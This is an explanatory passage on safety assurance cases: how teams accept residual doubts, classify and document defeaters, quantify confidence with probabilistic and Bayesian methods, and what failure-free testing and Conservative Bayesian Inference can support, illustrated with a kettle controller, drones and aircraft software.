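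They describe a similar problem with the vision system of a self-driving car. The system may misread scenes for many reasons, each rare, and still fail quite often overall. But if it misreads a single video frame and interprets the frames before and after correctly, the error has no consequence. The team therefore needs to know how long each error lasts as well as how many there are.

Barrett and colleagues found a contextual doubt that can't be assessed. They examined an argument that an AI model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks, which rested partly on the claim that the developer could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. Suppose a doubt remains about whether the monitoring would notice such an attack within the first day. To accept that doubt, experts must estimate how likely and how harmful the attack would be, but they can't describe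 a kind of attack that nobody has seen. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more weight on resilience. The difficulty of estimating the risk doesn't show that it is small, so it is no reason to accept the doubt.

### What a team must write down to accept a doubt

The first two entries are the consequence and the likelihood. For every residual doubt, Bloomfield and Rushby require the team to show that the likelihood of having wrongly judged it residual, combined with the worst possible consequences, falls below a threshold of concern. They distinguish four levels:

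- **Significant:** one such doubt exceeds the threshold, so the team must eliminate or reduce it.
- **Minor:** one such doubt is below the threshold, but many together might exceed it. Ten proof obligations that rest on human review might be acceptable, but not a hundred.
- **Manageable:** the team has kept the number and combined severity of a class of minor doubts below the threshold.
- **Negligible:** even many doubts of this kind stay below the threshold, as with a tool's warnings about programming style.

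Assurance 2.0 allows only manageable and negligible doubts to remain at the final assessment. Experts use their judgement to set the threshold and estimate the risks, and Barrett and colleagues object that the method requires a risk assessment without saying how to do one. Two competent teams could therefore assign the same doubt to different levels.

The third entry is the reason the risk is tolerable, which gives an assessor something specific to disagree with. The fourth is an owner, a named person who must act if that reason stops being true. Bloomfield and Rushby do not list an owner among their conditions, but an accepted doubt needs one, as an assumption does, because circumstances change after the case is finished.

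For the kettle, the record of one accepted doubt could look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Doubt | Relays from later production batches may stick sooner than the tested ones. |
| Worst consequence | The heater stays on until a separate thermal fuse cuts the power, and the customer needs a new kettle. |
| Likelihood | Low. The supplier tests samples from every batch, and none of the last 40 batches failed. |
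| Reason for acceptance | The fuse works independently of the relay, and a separate claim with its own test evidence covers it. |
| Owner | The engineer responsible for purchased parts |
| Reopen if | The supplier changes the contact material, or customers return kettles with blown fuses. |

Without the fuse, the worst consequence would be a fire, and the same likelihood would probably not be low enough.

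### A taxonomy of defeaters

A checklist can make the search for doubts less dependent on the reviewers' imagination. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, looked for published safety arguments from 2004 to 2024 that included defeaters. Many papers contained part of an assurance case but no defeaters, and the final set, which included the team's own work on small drones, came to six safety arguments from ten papers. Two of the researchers labelled the defeaters independently, then agreed on seven categories. Their examples all concern drones:

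| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Logical fallacies | The argument that the battery won't fail if it works correctly is circular. |
| Contextual | The pilot miscalculates how long the mission will take. |
| Evidence validity | The training data for a wind model left out local wind patterns around tall buildings. |
| Requirements | The interference detector cannot detect new forms of wireless communication. |
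| Structural | A short circuit damages the transmitter, and there is no backup. |
| Adversarial | An attacker jams the communications. |
| Uncertainty | Random turbulence makes the drone fail to avoid an obstacle. |

The first category contains 18 kinds of fallacy, which Gohar and colleagues adopted from an earlier taxonomy. The evidence category matters most for learned components. It includes data drift, in which conditions no longer match those the data described. The uncertainty category covers gaps in knowledge, chance and "unknown unknowns". The last of these is a reminder that reviewers may have missed something, but it doesn't identify what.

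"Real-world" in the title means that the defeaters come from published arguments, several of them by the same team, and not from accident records. The researchers acknowledge that the sample is small, that the categories overlap and that relying on existing literature may reinforce familiar patterns. Some of their examples are also debatable. They classify the argument that a drone is safe because its last 100 flights went well as the gambler's fallacy, the belief that past random events affect future ones. Those flights are at least some evidence of reliability, so the mistake is to treat them as enough to show that the drone is safe.

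Gohar and colleagues evaluated the taxonomy by applying it to an assurance case they were developing for a system that authorises drone flights. This shows that they can use it themselves, but they left studies with other users to future work, so nobody yet knows whether the taxonomy helps reviewers find more defeaters.

### Defeater Cards

A reviewer who finds a defeater still has to describe it well enough for somebody else to act on it years later. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, propose a standard form for this. They reviewed 46 papers, some of them on documentation in neighbouring fields such as AI auditing, and derived 16 criteria for a well-documented defeater. The criteria cover where the defeater came from, whether others can audit it, why it matters and where it applies, how well the response works, and what the people involved argued about. The resulting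 card has seven main parts and a space for comments:

| Part | Fields |
|---|---|
| Metadata | Identifier, tag, type, version, date, status |
| What? | Affected claim or evidence, description, source |
| Why? | Rationale, underlying assumptions, severity and potential impact |
| Who? | Automated tools used, expertise of the people involved |
| When? | Trigger, frequency, phase of the life cycle |
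| Where? | Component, operational context |
| How? | Monitoring and mitigation, reliability and validity of the mitigation, limitations, residual risks |

The card has a place for three of the entries needed to accept a doubt, but not for the owner. The consequence and likelihood go under severity and impact, and the reason goes under rationale. The "Who?" part records the professional background of those who raised or examined the defeater but leaves out personal identifiers to protect privacy, so a team that wants somebody to be answerable for an accepted doubt would have to add a field.

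Gohar and colleagues published two completed cards and put twelve more, from seven systems, in a public repository. The first card concerns a drone that flies beyond its pilot's sight and combines several sensors to avoid other aircraft. In glare or partial cloud the sensors can disagree, and the drone then alternates between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. The original argument treated combining the sensors as a source of reliability, a hidden assumption of the kind a defeater should expose. According to the card, combining the sensors amplifies errors when they are poorly calibrated.

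The same card also has flaws that a form can't prevent. Its main mitigation keeps the camera from pointing too close to the sun, which would help against glare but not against the radar clutter also listed as a cause. The article calls the challenged claim G1.2 in the text and C3.2 on the card, although traceability is one of the card's purposes. The second card, on a DNA circuit, has the status "mitigated" but lists residual risks from temperature and from chemicals that degrade. Assurance 2.0 would still require the team to justify accepting each of those risks.

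Gohar and colleagues present the two cards as a first demonstration that the form is usable and leave user studies and broader testing to later research. They found their own cards readable and recommend trying them first where one team develops a system and another maintains its safety case. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team documents many trivial defeaters thoroughly and leaves out the serious ones.

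## Putting a number on confidence

Two claims can both count as true in Assurance 2.0 even when the evidence for one is much stronger. A team deciding where to spend the rest of its test budget may want a finer measure. The usual choice is a subjective probability, a number between 0 and 1 that represents how strongly an assessor believes a claim. A confidence of 0.95 leaves a doubt of 0.05. Confidence in a claim is separate from any probability in the claim itself, such as a failure rate, which needs its own statistical evidence.

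### How much one piece of evidence adds

Let C be a claim and E a piece of evidence for it. P(C) is the assessor's confidence before seeing the evidence, called the prior, and P(C | E) is the confidence afterwards, called the posterior. Because a high posterior may only reflect a high prior, Bloomfield and Rushby judge evidence by confirmation measures, which isolate what the evidence contributed. One comes from John Maynard Keynes, and another from I. J. Good and Alan Turing's code-breaking in the Second World War:

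Keynes(C, E) = log [ P(C | E) / P(C) ]

Good(C, E) = log [ P(E | C) / P(E | ¬C) ]

The sign ¬ means "not". Keynes's measure compares confidence in the claim before and after seeing the evidence. Good's measure compares how probable the evidence is if the claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false. Both are positive when the evidence supports the claim, zero when it is irrelevant and negative when it counts against the claim.

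Suppose one engineer, already sure that the kettle's relay is fast enough, runs a test that most slow relays would also pass. Another engineer has no opinion and runs a test that slow relays nearly always fail. Both relays pass. With invented probabilities and logarithms to base 10, the results are:

| | Sure engineer, weak test | Neutral engineer, strong test |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence before the test | 0.95 | 0.50 |
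| Chance of a pass if the claim is true | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Chance of a pass if the claim is false | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Confidence after the test | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Keynes's measure | 0.004 | 0.28 |
| Good's measure | 0.09 | 1.29 |

The two engineers end up equally confident, but only the second has learned much from the test. If the sure engineer had run the strong test, Good's measure would still be 1.29, but Keynes's would be only 0.02, because a confidence of 0.95 can rise only slightly. Good's measure is therefore better for judging the test itself. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using several measures, partly because assessors using Good's must ask how likely they would be to see the same evidence if the claim were false. They also let assessors use words such as "neutral" and "confident" instead of exact figures, or simply think through the comparison.

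Sceptics doubt that people can estimate such probabilities. In one experiment, people read about Linda, a former philosophy student concerned with social justice. Most thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Bloomfield and Rushby favour the explanation that people were judging which statement the description supported better. If so, confirmation measures fit the way people naturally weigh evidence.

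Evidence can raise confidence in a compound claim without supporting every part of it. The description of Linda, for example, supports her feminism but not her job. Similarly, a report on the relay's speed might raise confidence that the relay is "fast and durable" even if it contains nothing about durability, so assessors need to check each part separately.

### Why a different kind of evidence adds more

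Suppose a team has evidence E₁ and is considering more evidence, E₂. Bloomfield and Rushby derive this equation from the rules of probability:

P(C | E₁ ∧ E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C ∧ E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

The left side is the factor by which E₂ would raise confidence in the claim. The right side is large when E₂ would be surprising given E₁ alone but expected if the claim were also true. After a successful test campaign, another success of the same kind is already expected, so it would raise confidence only slightly.

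For example, let the claim be that the kettle's generated software never raises a runtime exception, and let confidence after one test campaign be 0.80. Assume that any further check will succeed if the claim is true. If it is false, the first campaign has already missed the fault, so a similar campaign might miss it again nine times out of ten. A static analysis looks for faults in another way and might miss it only twice in ten. Confidence after a success is then:

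- Another test campaign: 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.90) ≈ 0.82
- Static analysis: 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20) ≈ 0.95

Combining two sources of evidence adds confidence when they miss different faults, and giving them different names does not ensure that. If a coding agent writes a second test suite from the same misunderstood request, the assurance case may list the suite as new evidence, but the suite would probably miss the same faults as the first.

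### Two rules for combining claims

Once assessors have accepted the evidence, they can carry their confidence up the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby originally offered two rules. The product rule multiplies confidence in the side-claim by confidence in each of the smaller claims. Take the kettle's claims about the sensor, the software and the relay, each with a confidence of 0.95, and a side-claim at 0.99 that the three are enough:

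0.99 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.849

This is the probability that all four are true if they are independent. The sum-of-doubts rule adds the doubts and needs no such assumption:

0.01 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.16

Confidence in the top claim is then at least 0.84. The two results are close here because the doubts are small and few. With a hundred claims at 0.99 each, the product rule gives 0.37 and the sum-of-doubts rule gives zero.

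If the manufacturer deletes the relay claim and all its evidence, the score improves under both rules because fewer claims could be false. The product rises from 0.849 to about 0.893, and the sum-of-doubts result rises from 0.84 to 0.89, even though the team now knows less about the kettle. Bloomfield and Rushby pointed out this effect themselves, and answered that the side-claim would no longer hold, since the sensor and the software can't switch off the heater without a relay. That is correct, but the calculation is right only if somebody notices and lowers the 0.99.

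The rules also ignore the structure of the argument, so the result at the top is the product of the values at the bottom however the author arranges the steps between them. In August 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby added a note to their paper withdrawing both rules for general use, because they had since developed more precise methods.

### Formulas that depend on the reasoning

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, explain the new approach. They ask how much of the doubt about the larger claim each smaller claim removes. The answer depends on why the author split the claim. Their summary applies different formulas to three smaller claims with confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, written c₁, c₂ and c₃, and doubts d₁, d₂ and d₃:

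| How the smaller claims support the larger one | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity: they remove doubts about the same thing in independent ways | 1 − d₁ × d₂ × d₃ | 0.997 |
| Containment: one removes every doubt that the others remove | the largest of c₁, c₂ and c₃ | 0.90 |
| Partition: each covers a separate situation, here with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃ | 0.865 |
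| Sequence: each depends on the ones before it, here with conditional confidences of 0.89 and 0.95 | c₁ × P(second, given first) × P(third, given both) | 0.761 |
| Old product rule | c₁ × c₂ × c₃ | 0.612 |
| Old sum-of-doubts rule | 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + d₃) | 0.55 |

Assessors then multiply the result by their confidence in the side-claim. Changing the formula moves the result from 0.55 to 0.997, far more than most disagreements about the inputs would, so the case needs a justification for the formula too.

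Multiplying confidences, as the old method did, is still right for some arguments. In an earlier example, a developer must detect a new cyberattack, revise the safety case and take an AI model offline. These stages form a sequence, since each matters only if the previous one succeeded. Confidences of 48%, 81% and 56% give a result of about 22%, which Bloomfield and Rushby had called an approximation under the old method and now regard as exact. The kettle's sensor, software and relay also have to work in sequence, so the new method still gives about 0.849 if the 0.95s already take the earlier stages into account.

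The diversity formula depends heavily on independence. It gives 74% for two smaller claims at 49% each, but the true figure could be anywhere from 49%, if they remove the same doubts, to 98%, if they remove entirely different ones. In another of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code and static analysis gives 90%, which combine to 99.5%. But Bloomfield and Rushby are only 90% confident in the side-claim that the two methods are diverse and adequate, and multiplying by that figure leaves just under 90%. This is less than testing provided alone, so deleting the static analysis and its side-claim would again raise the score. If the only worry is that the methods may not be independent, it makes more sense to fall back on the 95% from testing in that case than to assume no support at all.

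The partition formula also needs care. Bloomfield and Rushby assign 60% of the risk to one hazard, 30% to another and 10% to all other cases, with confidences of 90%, 95% and 80%. The weighted average is 90.5%. That average is reasonable if exactly one of the three situations will arise and nobody knows which. But a claim that the system is safe in all three can't be more probable than its least probable part, which is 80%.

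### Subjective logic

A single probability doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. Someone who has never seen a particular coin and someone who has tossed it a thousand times may both give heads a probability of 0.5. Subjective logic separates these cases by dividing an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. A fourth number, the base rate, is the probability assumed when there is no evidence.

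Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, which is mainly about changing confidence while a system operates, give the formulas for turning counts into an opinion. With r successes, s failures and the usual weight of 2 for the lack of prior knowledge:

belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

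Their example is a neural network that detects traffic cones around road works. In testing it found 2,334 cones and missed 106. A smaller test with 22 hits and one miss would have almost the same hit rate:

| | Hit rate | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,334 hits, 106 misses | 0.957 | 0.956 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| 22 hits, 1 miss | 0.957 | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Each opinion corresponds to a Beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each possible hit rate is. The curve is narrow for the large test and wide for the small one.

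The formulas measure only the uncertainty that comes from a small sample. Two thousand pictures taken in good weather would produce the same tiny uncertainty as two thousand taken across every season. Herd and Heinemann therefore add uncertainty by hand for what they do not know about the quality of the data.

A belief of 0.956 describes whether the network will find the next cone, not whether its performance is good enough. The large test would be strong evidence that the network meets a required hit rate of 90%, but also strong evidence that it falls short of 99%. An assessor who copies 0.956 into the case as confidence in "the detector performs adequately" has skipped the step of showing that the measured hit rate is adequate.

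### Bayesian networks

The diversity formula assumes independence, and subjective logic usually makes the same assumption when it combines separate sources. A Bayesian network can represent dependence. It is a graph in which each node represents something uncertain, and an arrow from one node to another means the probabilities of the second depend on the first. Each node has a table of these probabilities, and software uses the tables to update the whole network when somebody learns the state of one node.

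Suppose a coding agent writes both the kettle's controller software and its test oracle, the program that decides whether each output is correct, from the same specification. The specification may contain the wrong switch-off temperature. The network has arrows from the specification to the software and the oracle, and from both of those to the test result. The following probabilities are again invented:

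- The specification is correct with probability 0.95.
- If it is correct, the software is correct with probability 0.90. Correct software always passes, and faulty software passes with probability 0.05.
- If the specification is wrong, the software is wrong too, and the oracle makes the same mistake and accepts it with probability 0.90.

The probability that the software is correct and passes is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. The probability that it is wrong and passes is 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.90 ≈ 0.050. After a pass, confidence in the software is 0.855 / (0.855 + 0.050) ≈ 0.945. An assessor who ignored the shared specification and assumed that the tests catch 95% of all wrong software would get 0.992. Most of the remaining doubt comes from the specification, so a review by someone who knows kettles would help more than another thousand tests with the same oracle.

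Bloomfield and Rushby work through a larger network of this kind and find that a poor oracle weakens the evidence from testing, and that checking before testing whether the specification is testable makes a faulty system less likely to pass. They concede that they "plucked from the air" their probabilities, and value the exercise for what it shows about the relationships in the network. They also warn against generating a network automatically from an assurance case, because a case shows which claims support which but not that the software and its oracle share a source, so a person has to add that link.

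### Counterexamples to published methods

Many researchers have proposed methods for calculating confidence in a whole argument. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve of them for NASA. Five used Bayesian networks, one used weighted averages, and six used Dempster–Shafer theory or related approaches. Like subjective logic, these approaches can leave part of a belief uncommitted. Graydon and Holloway first tried to reproduce each method's published example, then changed the example in ways where it was obvious how the method should respond. They kept the original weights and formulas, which made it harder to object that they had misused the method.

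Graydon and Holloway found that nine of the twelve methods gave implausible results. They could not test the other three, because two lacked a replicable example and the third's example was not a suitable basis for a variant. Later papers often report incorrectly that all twelve failed.

In six of the nine methods, good evidence could hide bad or missing evidence elsewhere. One Dempster–Shafer method rates how sufficient and how insufficient the support for a claim is, and leaves the rest as uncertainty. Graydon and Holloway gave it an argument with 21 hazards:

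| Argument | Sufficient | Insufficient | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable evidence for all 21 hazards | 0.801 | 0.101 | 0.099 |
| Evidence for one hazard strongly unfavourable | 0.765 | 0.139 | 0.096 |
| The same, but with 19 of the other hazards merged into one | 0.079 | 0.053 | 0.868 |

The method accepts the second argument, even though one hazard is apparently uncontrolled, but rejects the third, which describes the same system with the same evidence. How finely analysts divide hazards is partly a matter of taste, yet it had a large effect on the result in three of the methods.

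A method based on Bayesian networks had the opposite weakness: its result barely changed when a crucial input did. In its example, confidence that a system was safe was 89.5%, given 85% confidence that the list of hazards was complete. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the list's completeness to 0.1%, confidence in safety fell only to 86.4%. Another method rated a hazard log partly on whether an independent person had checked it and whether information on the staff's competence was available. Two engineers known to be incompetent could earn a very high rating, because evidence of their incompetence counted as information on their competence.

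There was little evidence that the methods work. One method's developers compared it with the judgements of 31 master's students. Its results differed from the students' judgements by about as much as the students' own judgements changed when they repeated an assessment. This is encouraging, but the developers had used the same experiment to set the method's parameters. In a survey about another method, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate. Nobody had shown that systems with higher scores had fewer accidents.

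### Replies to the counterexamples

Graydon and Holloway accept that a few counterexamples do not show that a method is usually wrong, but answer that the method's proponents would then have to show how accurate it is in typical use. They suggest testing whether different assessors get similar results from the same argument, whether acceptable arguments for the same system get similar scores, and whether the scores predict accidents.

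Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021), in *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*, trace some of the failures to the way earlier Bayesian networks handle false premises. These networks include the chance that a conclusion is true even though a premise is false. People can rarely estimate that chance, and a generous guess keeps confidence high after a crucial premise has failed. Nešić and colleagues leave those possibilities out, which gives a lower limit. If the argument fits its rule of inference exactly and the premises are independent given the evidence:

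P(conclusion) ≥ P(rule holds) × P(premise 1) × … × P(premise n)

They report that this gives the expected results on Graydon and Holloway's test cases. However, the lower limit is again a product, so twenty premises at 0.95 give 0.36 even with a perfect rule. A reader cannot tell from that figure whether the argument is weak or merely long.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that a calculation should never have to detect a broken argument. In Assurance 2.0, assessors calculate confidence only after they have resolved the defeaters and judged the argument sound. A claim with strongly unfavourable evidence would fail that check, so they would not calculate a score. This answers the example with 21 hazards, provided the assessors notice the bad evidence. But if they accept a claim with some hesitation, a weighted average can still hide their doubt.

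They also dismiss the problem of dividing hazards as contrived, arguing that the divisions in a real argument are natural. In the example they discuss, two claims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but splitting the first into ten claims at 95% each raises the average to 90.9%. A better answer is to use the weights already in their formula. If the ten new claims share the original claim's weight, the average stays at 72.5%, although somebody then has to justify the weights.

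Multiplying by confidence in the side-claim does make the result reflect doubt about the list of hazards. With 90% confidence in the smaller claims, the result is 76.5% if confidence in the list is 85%, and 0.09% if it is 0.1%. But Bloomfield and Rushby define confidence as the probability that a claim is true, and 0.09% is a strange value for that probability because a system with a worthless hazard analysis may still be safe. The figure makes sense as a lower limit on how much the case supports the claim, but readers could easily mistake it for a prediction of disaster.

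Both replies rely on worked examples, as the original proposals did. Neither reports the trials with assessors or the comparison with accident records that Graydon and Holloway asked for.

### Refusing a score or using it to compare

Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic to assess confidence*, prefer not to score confidence, because a number does not show how strong the knowledge behind it is, and this information is lost once the number enters a calculation. They call a claim true or false only if the evidence points consistently one way, its interpretation is uncontroversial, its source is trustworthy and its methods are sound. Otherwise they call the claim uncertain, unless the team can safely assume it because there are reliable ways to enforce it or to detect when it stops being true. If the justification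 for a reasoning step is false or uncertain, the conclusion is uncertain, however good the rest of the argument is.

Hafver and colleagues illustrate their method with a tool that uses machine learning to find cracks in photographs. The top claim is that the tool finds cracks as well as experts inspecting the structure up close. The example has strong evidence that the tool matches experts who look at the same photographs. But experts might find more cracks on site than in photographs, and nobody has settled that doubt, so the top claim is uncertain. A weighted average could have hidden the doubt behind the good test results. Hafver and colleagues advise against a probabilistic version of their rule because it would suggest more precision than the knowledge supports. They have not yet tested their method on real cases.

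Without numbers, all uncertainties look alike. The top claim is uncertain whether the argument has one small gap or a dozen serious ones. Hafver and colleagues reply that a team should resolve every uncertainty before anyone accepts the argument, but a team with a limited budget still has to decide where to start.

Words can also mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that people understood "fair chance" differently before the Bay of Pigs invasion, which contributed to its failure. They contrast this with the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, where managers relied on numerical risk estimates although engineers had serious concerns about seals in cold weather. In an earlier report, they argued that no single measurement can capture confidence in a case. Numbers remain secondary in their method, and they recommend using them mainly to compare arguments, find weak spots and decide how much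 effort a less critical system deserves.

A comparison can be useful even if the numbers are rough. Suppose an early design of the kettle has no thermal fuse, and confidence that the heater switches off in time is 0.849. The manufacturer can pay for a longer relay test, which might raise confidence in the relay from 0.95 to 0.99 and overall confidence to about 0.885. Or it can add a fuse that works independently of the other parts. At 0.90 confidence in the fuse, the diversity formula gives about 0.985, and even at 0.50 it gives 0.924. Both results are higher than the longer test would give, so the engineers can choose the fuse without agreeing on its exact figure. They still need to check that it is independent, because a fault that disables the relay and the fuse together would undo most of the advantage.

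Using the same 0.985 to approve the kettle for sale is much harder to defend. Errors that affect both designs may cancel out in a comparison, but they count in full when one score is checked against a fixed threshold. Graydon and Holloway also found that few of the published methods explain how to turn a score into a decision. Without that explanation, a reader who sees 80% confidence in safety can't tell whether that is enough.

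## What test results can support

Some claims include a probability, for example that the kettle's controller fails at most once in a thousand times to switch off an empty kettle. Engineers can support such a claim by testing the controller many times and calculating how likely it would have been to pass those tests if the claim were false.

### Counting tests without a failure

Call each occasion when the controller has to act a demand, and let p be the probability that it fails on any one demand. If the demands are independent, the controller gets through n of them without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers often ask for 95% confidence, which means choosing n so that a controller at the limit would pass at most one time in twenty:

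(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ log 0.05 / log (1 − p)

For p = 0.001, this gives 2,995 tests. Stricter limits need proportionally more:

| Failure probability to rule out | Failure-free tests for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, round these figures to 3/p and 4.6/p, which are easy to remember.

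The 95% describes the test plan. It is not the probability that the claim is true, which also depends on what the assessor believed before testing. That probability is almost exactly 95% if the assessor initially considered every value of p between 0 and 1 equally likely.

### Why testing cannot reach one failure in a billion hours

For software that runs continuously, engineers count hours and use a failure rate λ, so that the probability of t hours without a failure is e^(−λt). Suppose the software has run for n hours without failing, and the assessor had no reason to favour any failure rate over another. Averaging over all rates gives:

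P(t more hours without failure) = ∫ e^(−λ(n+t)) dλ / ∫ e^(−λn) dλ = n / (n + t)

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that after n failure-free hours, the chance of another n hours without failure is only one half, and the chance of another 10n is 1/11. The chances are this low because an n-hour test can't rule out software that fails once every n hours on average, which would still pass 37% of the time.

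Aviation rules require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the life of an aircraft type. Engineers translate this into a rate of about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. To establish even odds of a billion failure-free hours by testing alone, a team would have to test for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need over a century. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁹ with 95% confidence would take three times as long.

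Fixing faults as they are found doesn't reduce the amount of testing needed. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system whose developers repaired it after each failure. Total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130. Common faults show up early, so each later repair removes a rarer fault and improves the software less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of execution. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also conclude that models of this repair process can't avoid the need for excessive testing.

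One solution is to require less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance under which assessors never assumed a failure probability lower than one in 10,000 for safety-critical software, which encourages designers to add separate protection. The kettle's thermal fuse is protection of this kind. If the controller and the fuse each fail once in a thousand demands, and their failures are independent, they fail together once in a million demands, yet the manufacturer can test each of them with only a few thousand demands.

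### Starting from confidence that there is no critical fault

Airlines use software that has not had 114,000 years of testing. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that certifiers do not rely on testing alone, because the way the software was developed and checked already gives them confidence that it has few or no critical faults. Conservative Bayesian Inference (CBI) combines this prior confidence with the test results. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) derives the version described here.

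The assessor supplies one number, P, which is the probability that the software contains no fault capable of causing a critical failure. Software without such a fault survives any number of demands. If there is a fault, the software fails on each demand with some unknown probability q. After n demands without a failure, Bayes' theorem gives the probability of surviving m more:

R = [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(n+m)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^n]

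Strigini and Povyakalo doubt that experts can estimate q, since people judge probabilities well mainly where they get regular feedback, as weather forecasters do. CBI therefore uses whichever value of q makes R smallest. With P = 0.95, a test of 1,000 demands and a future of 10,000 demands, the results are:

| q | Chance that faulty software passes the test | Probability of a fault after the test | R |
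|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00004 | 0.000002 | above 0.9999 |
| 0.001 | 0.37 | 0.019 | 0.981 |
| 0.000243 | 0.78 | 0.040 | 0.964 |
| 0.0001 | 0.90 | 0.045 | 0.971 |
| 0.00001 | 0.99 | 0.050 | 0.995 |

The test would have revealed a frequent fault, and a very rare one would probably not cause a failure in future use either. The worst case is a fault between these two, with a 78% chance of going undetected in the test and then a 91% chance of causing a failure within the next 10,000 demands.

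Strigini and Povyakalo prove that no mixture of possible values for q gives a worse result than the worst single value. If a mixture is replaced with the single q that has the same chance of passing the test, the denominator of R stays the same and the numerator can only fall. This is because a mixture passes the test largely thanks to its rarer faults, which are also the least likely to cause a failure later.

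Two checks support this result. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) solves a more general problem, and its solution requires the minimum to equal (1 − q)^m × (n + m)/n. Here that is 0.0876 × 11, which is again 0.964. Strigini and Povyakalo also state that the bound is above 80% when P = 0.5 and the future period is as long as the test, and the formula gives 83%.

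For long tests, the bound depends only on P and the ratio of the future's length to the test's. With P = 0.95, it is 0.987 for a future as long as the test, 0.964 for one ten times as long and 0.953 for one a hundred times as long. It never falls below 0.95, because fault-free software never fails. Bloomfield and Rushby summarise CBI by saying that an assessor with 95% prior confidence who sees n failure-free hours can expect another 10n. That is correct, but 0.95 of the 0.964 comes from the prior. The assessor who had only the test results and a uniform prior on the failure rate got 1/11 for the same future.

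Treating every q as equally likely for the remaining 5% would also be a mistake. It implies that faulty software fails on half of all demands on average, which looks cautious but makes a passed test almost conclusive. In the example above it would give 0.99995, far more than the 0.964 that the evidence can guarantee.

### Extending a claim in stages

An aircraft type may make between 100 million and a billion flights, but flight tests before certification may provide only about a thousand. Over such a long future, CBI gives little more than P itself. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) suggest that certifiers can first ask for confidence in six months of operation with a few aircraft, rather than in the whole future at once. If nothing goes wrong, those months add evidence for a claim about the next six months with a larger fleet.

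Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, turn this into a method for deciding how fast to deploy self-driving vehicles. They calculate the longest future for which a required confidence holds, and call it the confidence horizon. For 95% confidence in a future without mishaps, the prior has to be at least:

| Future operation, as a multiple of past operation | Required P |
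|---|---|
| 10 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 |

With P = 0.92, a fleet of constant size that has operated safely for one year has a horizon of five years. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, the growing fleet reaches the same amount of operation sooner, so the horizon after one safe year is only about 1.45 years. Doubling the production rate after five safe years would cut the horizon from 7.2 years to 5.8. A manufacturer can use this calculation to decide whether its evidence supports its planned rate of sales.

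If a fault causes failures fairly often, releasing the software in stages will probably reveal it while few people are exposed, which limits the harm provided the company then stops the rollout. Staging doesn't make the software itself any safer. If there is a 5% chance of a critical fault on the first day, there is still up to a 5% chance that the fault eventually causes a failure.

### What justifies the prior

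Strigini (2025) uses an example about new airliners to show how much depends on the prior. Suppose 90% of properly certified models have an accident probability of at most 10⁻⁷ per flight, but the other 10% have one of 10⁻². A passenger on a new model then faces a risk of up to about 10⁻³, nearly all of it from the chance that the certifiers were wrong. Bishop and colleagues give two real examples of such errors: the first Ariane 5 rocket, whose control system was certain to destroy it, and early Space Shuttle software, which had a 1 in 67 chance of failing to start properly. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (2024), by the same researchers, also cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima.

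Strigini and Povyakalo describe two ways to argue for a high P. A company can point to similar products from the same process that turned out to have no faults, or it can show that the product had few faults to begin with and that its checks catch a high percentage of faults. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for the argument from track record. If an assessor starts with no opinion about a process and it then succeeds n times out of n, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 0.95 takes 18 successes. The assessor must also know that those 18 products had no faults, but can observe only that they have not failed so far.

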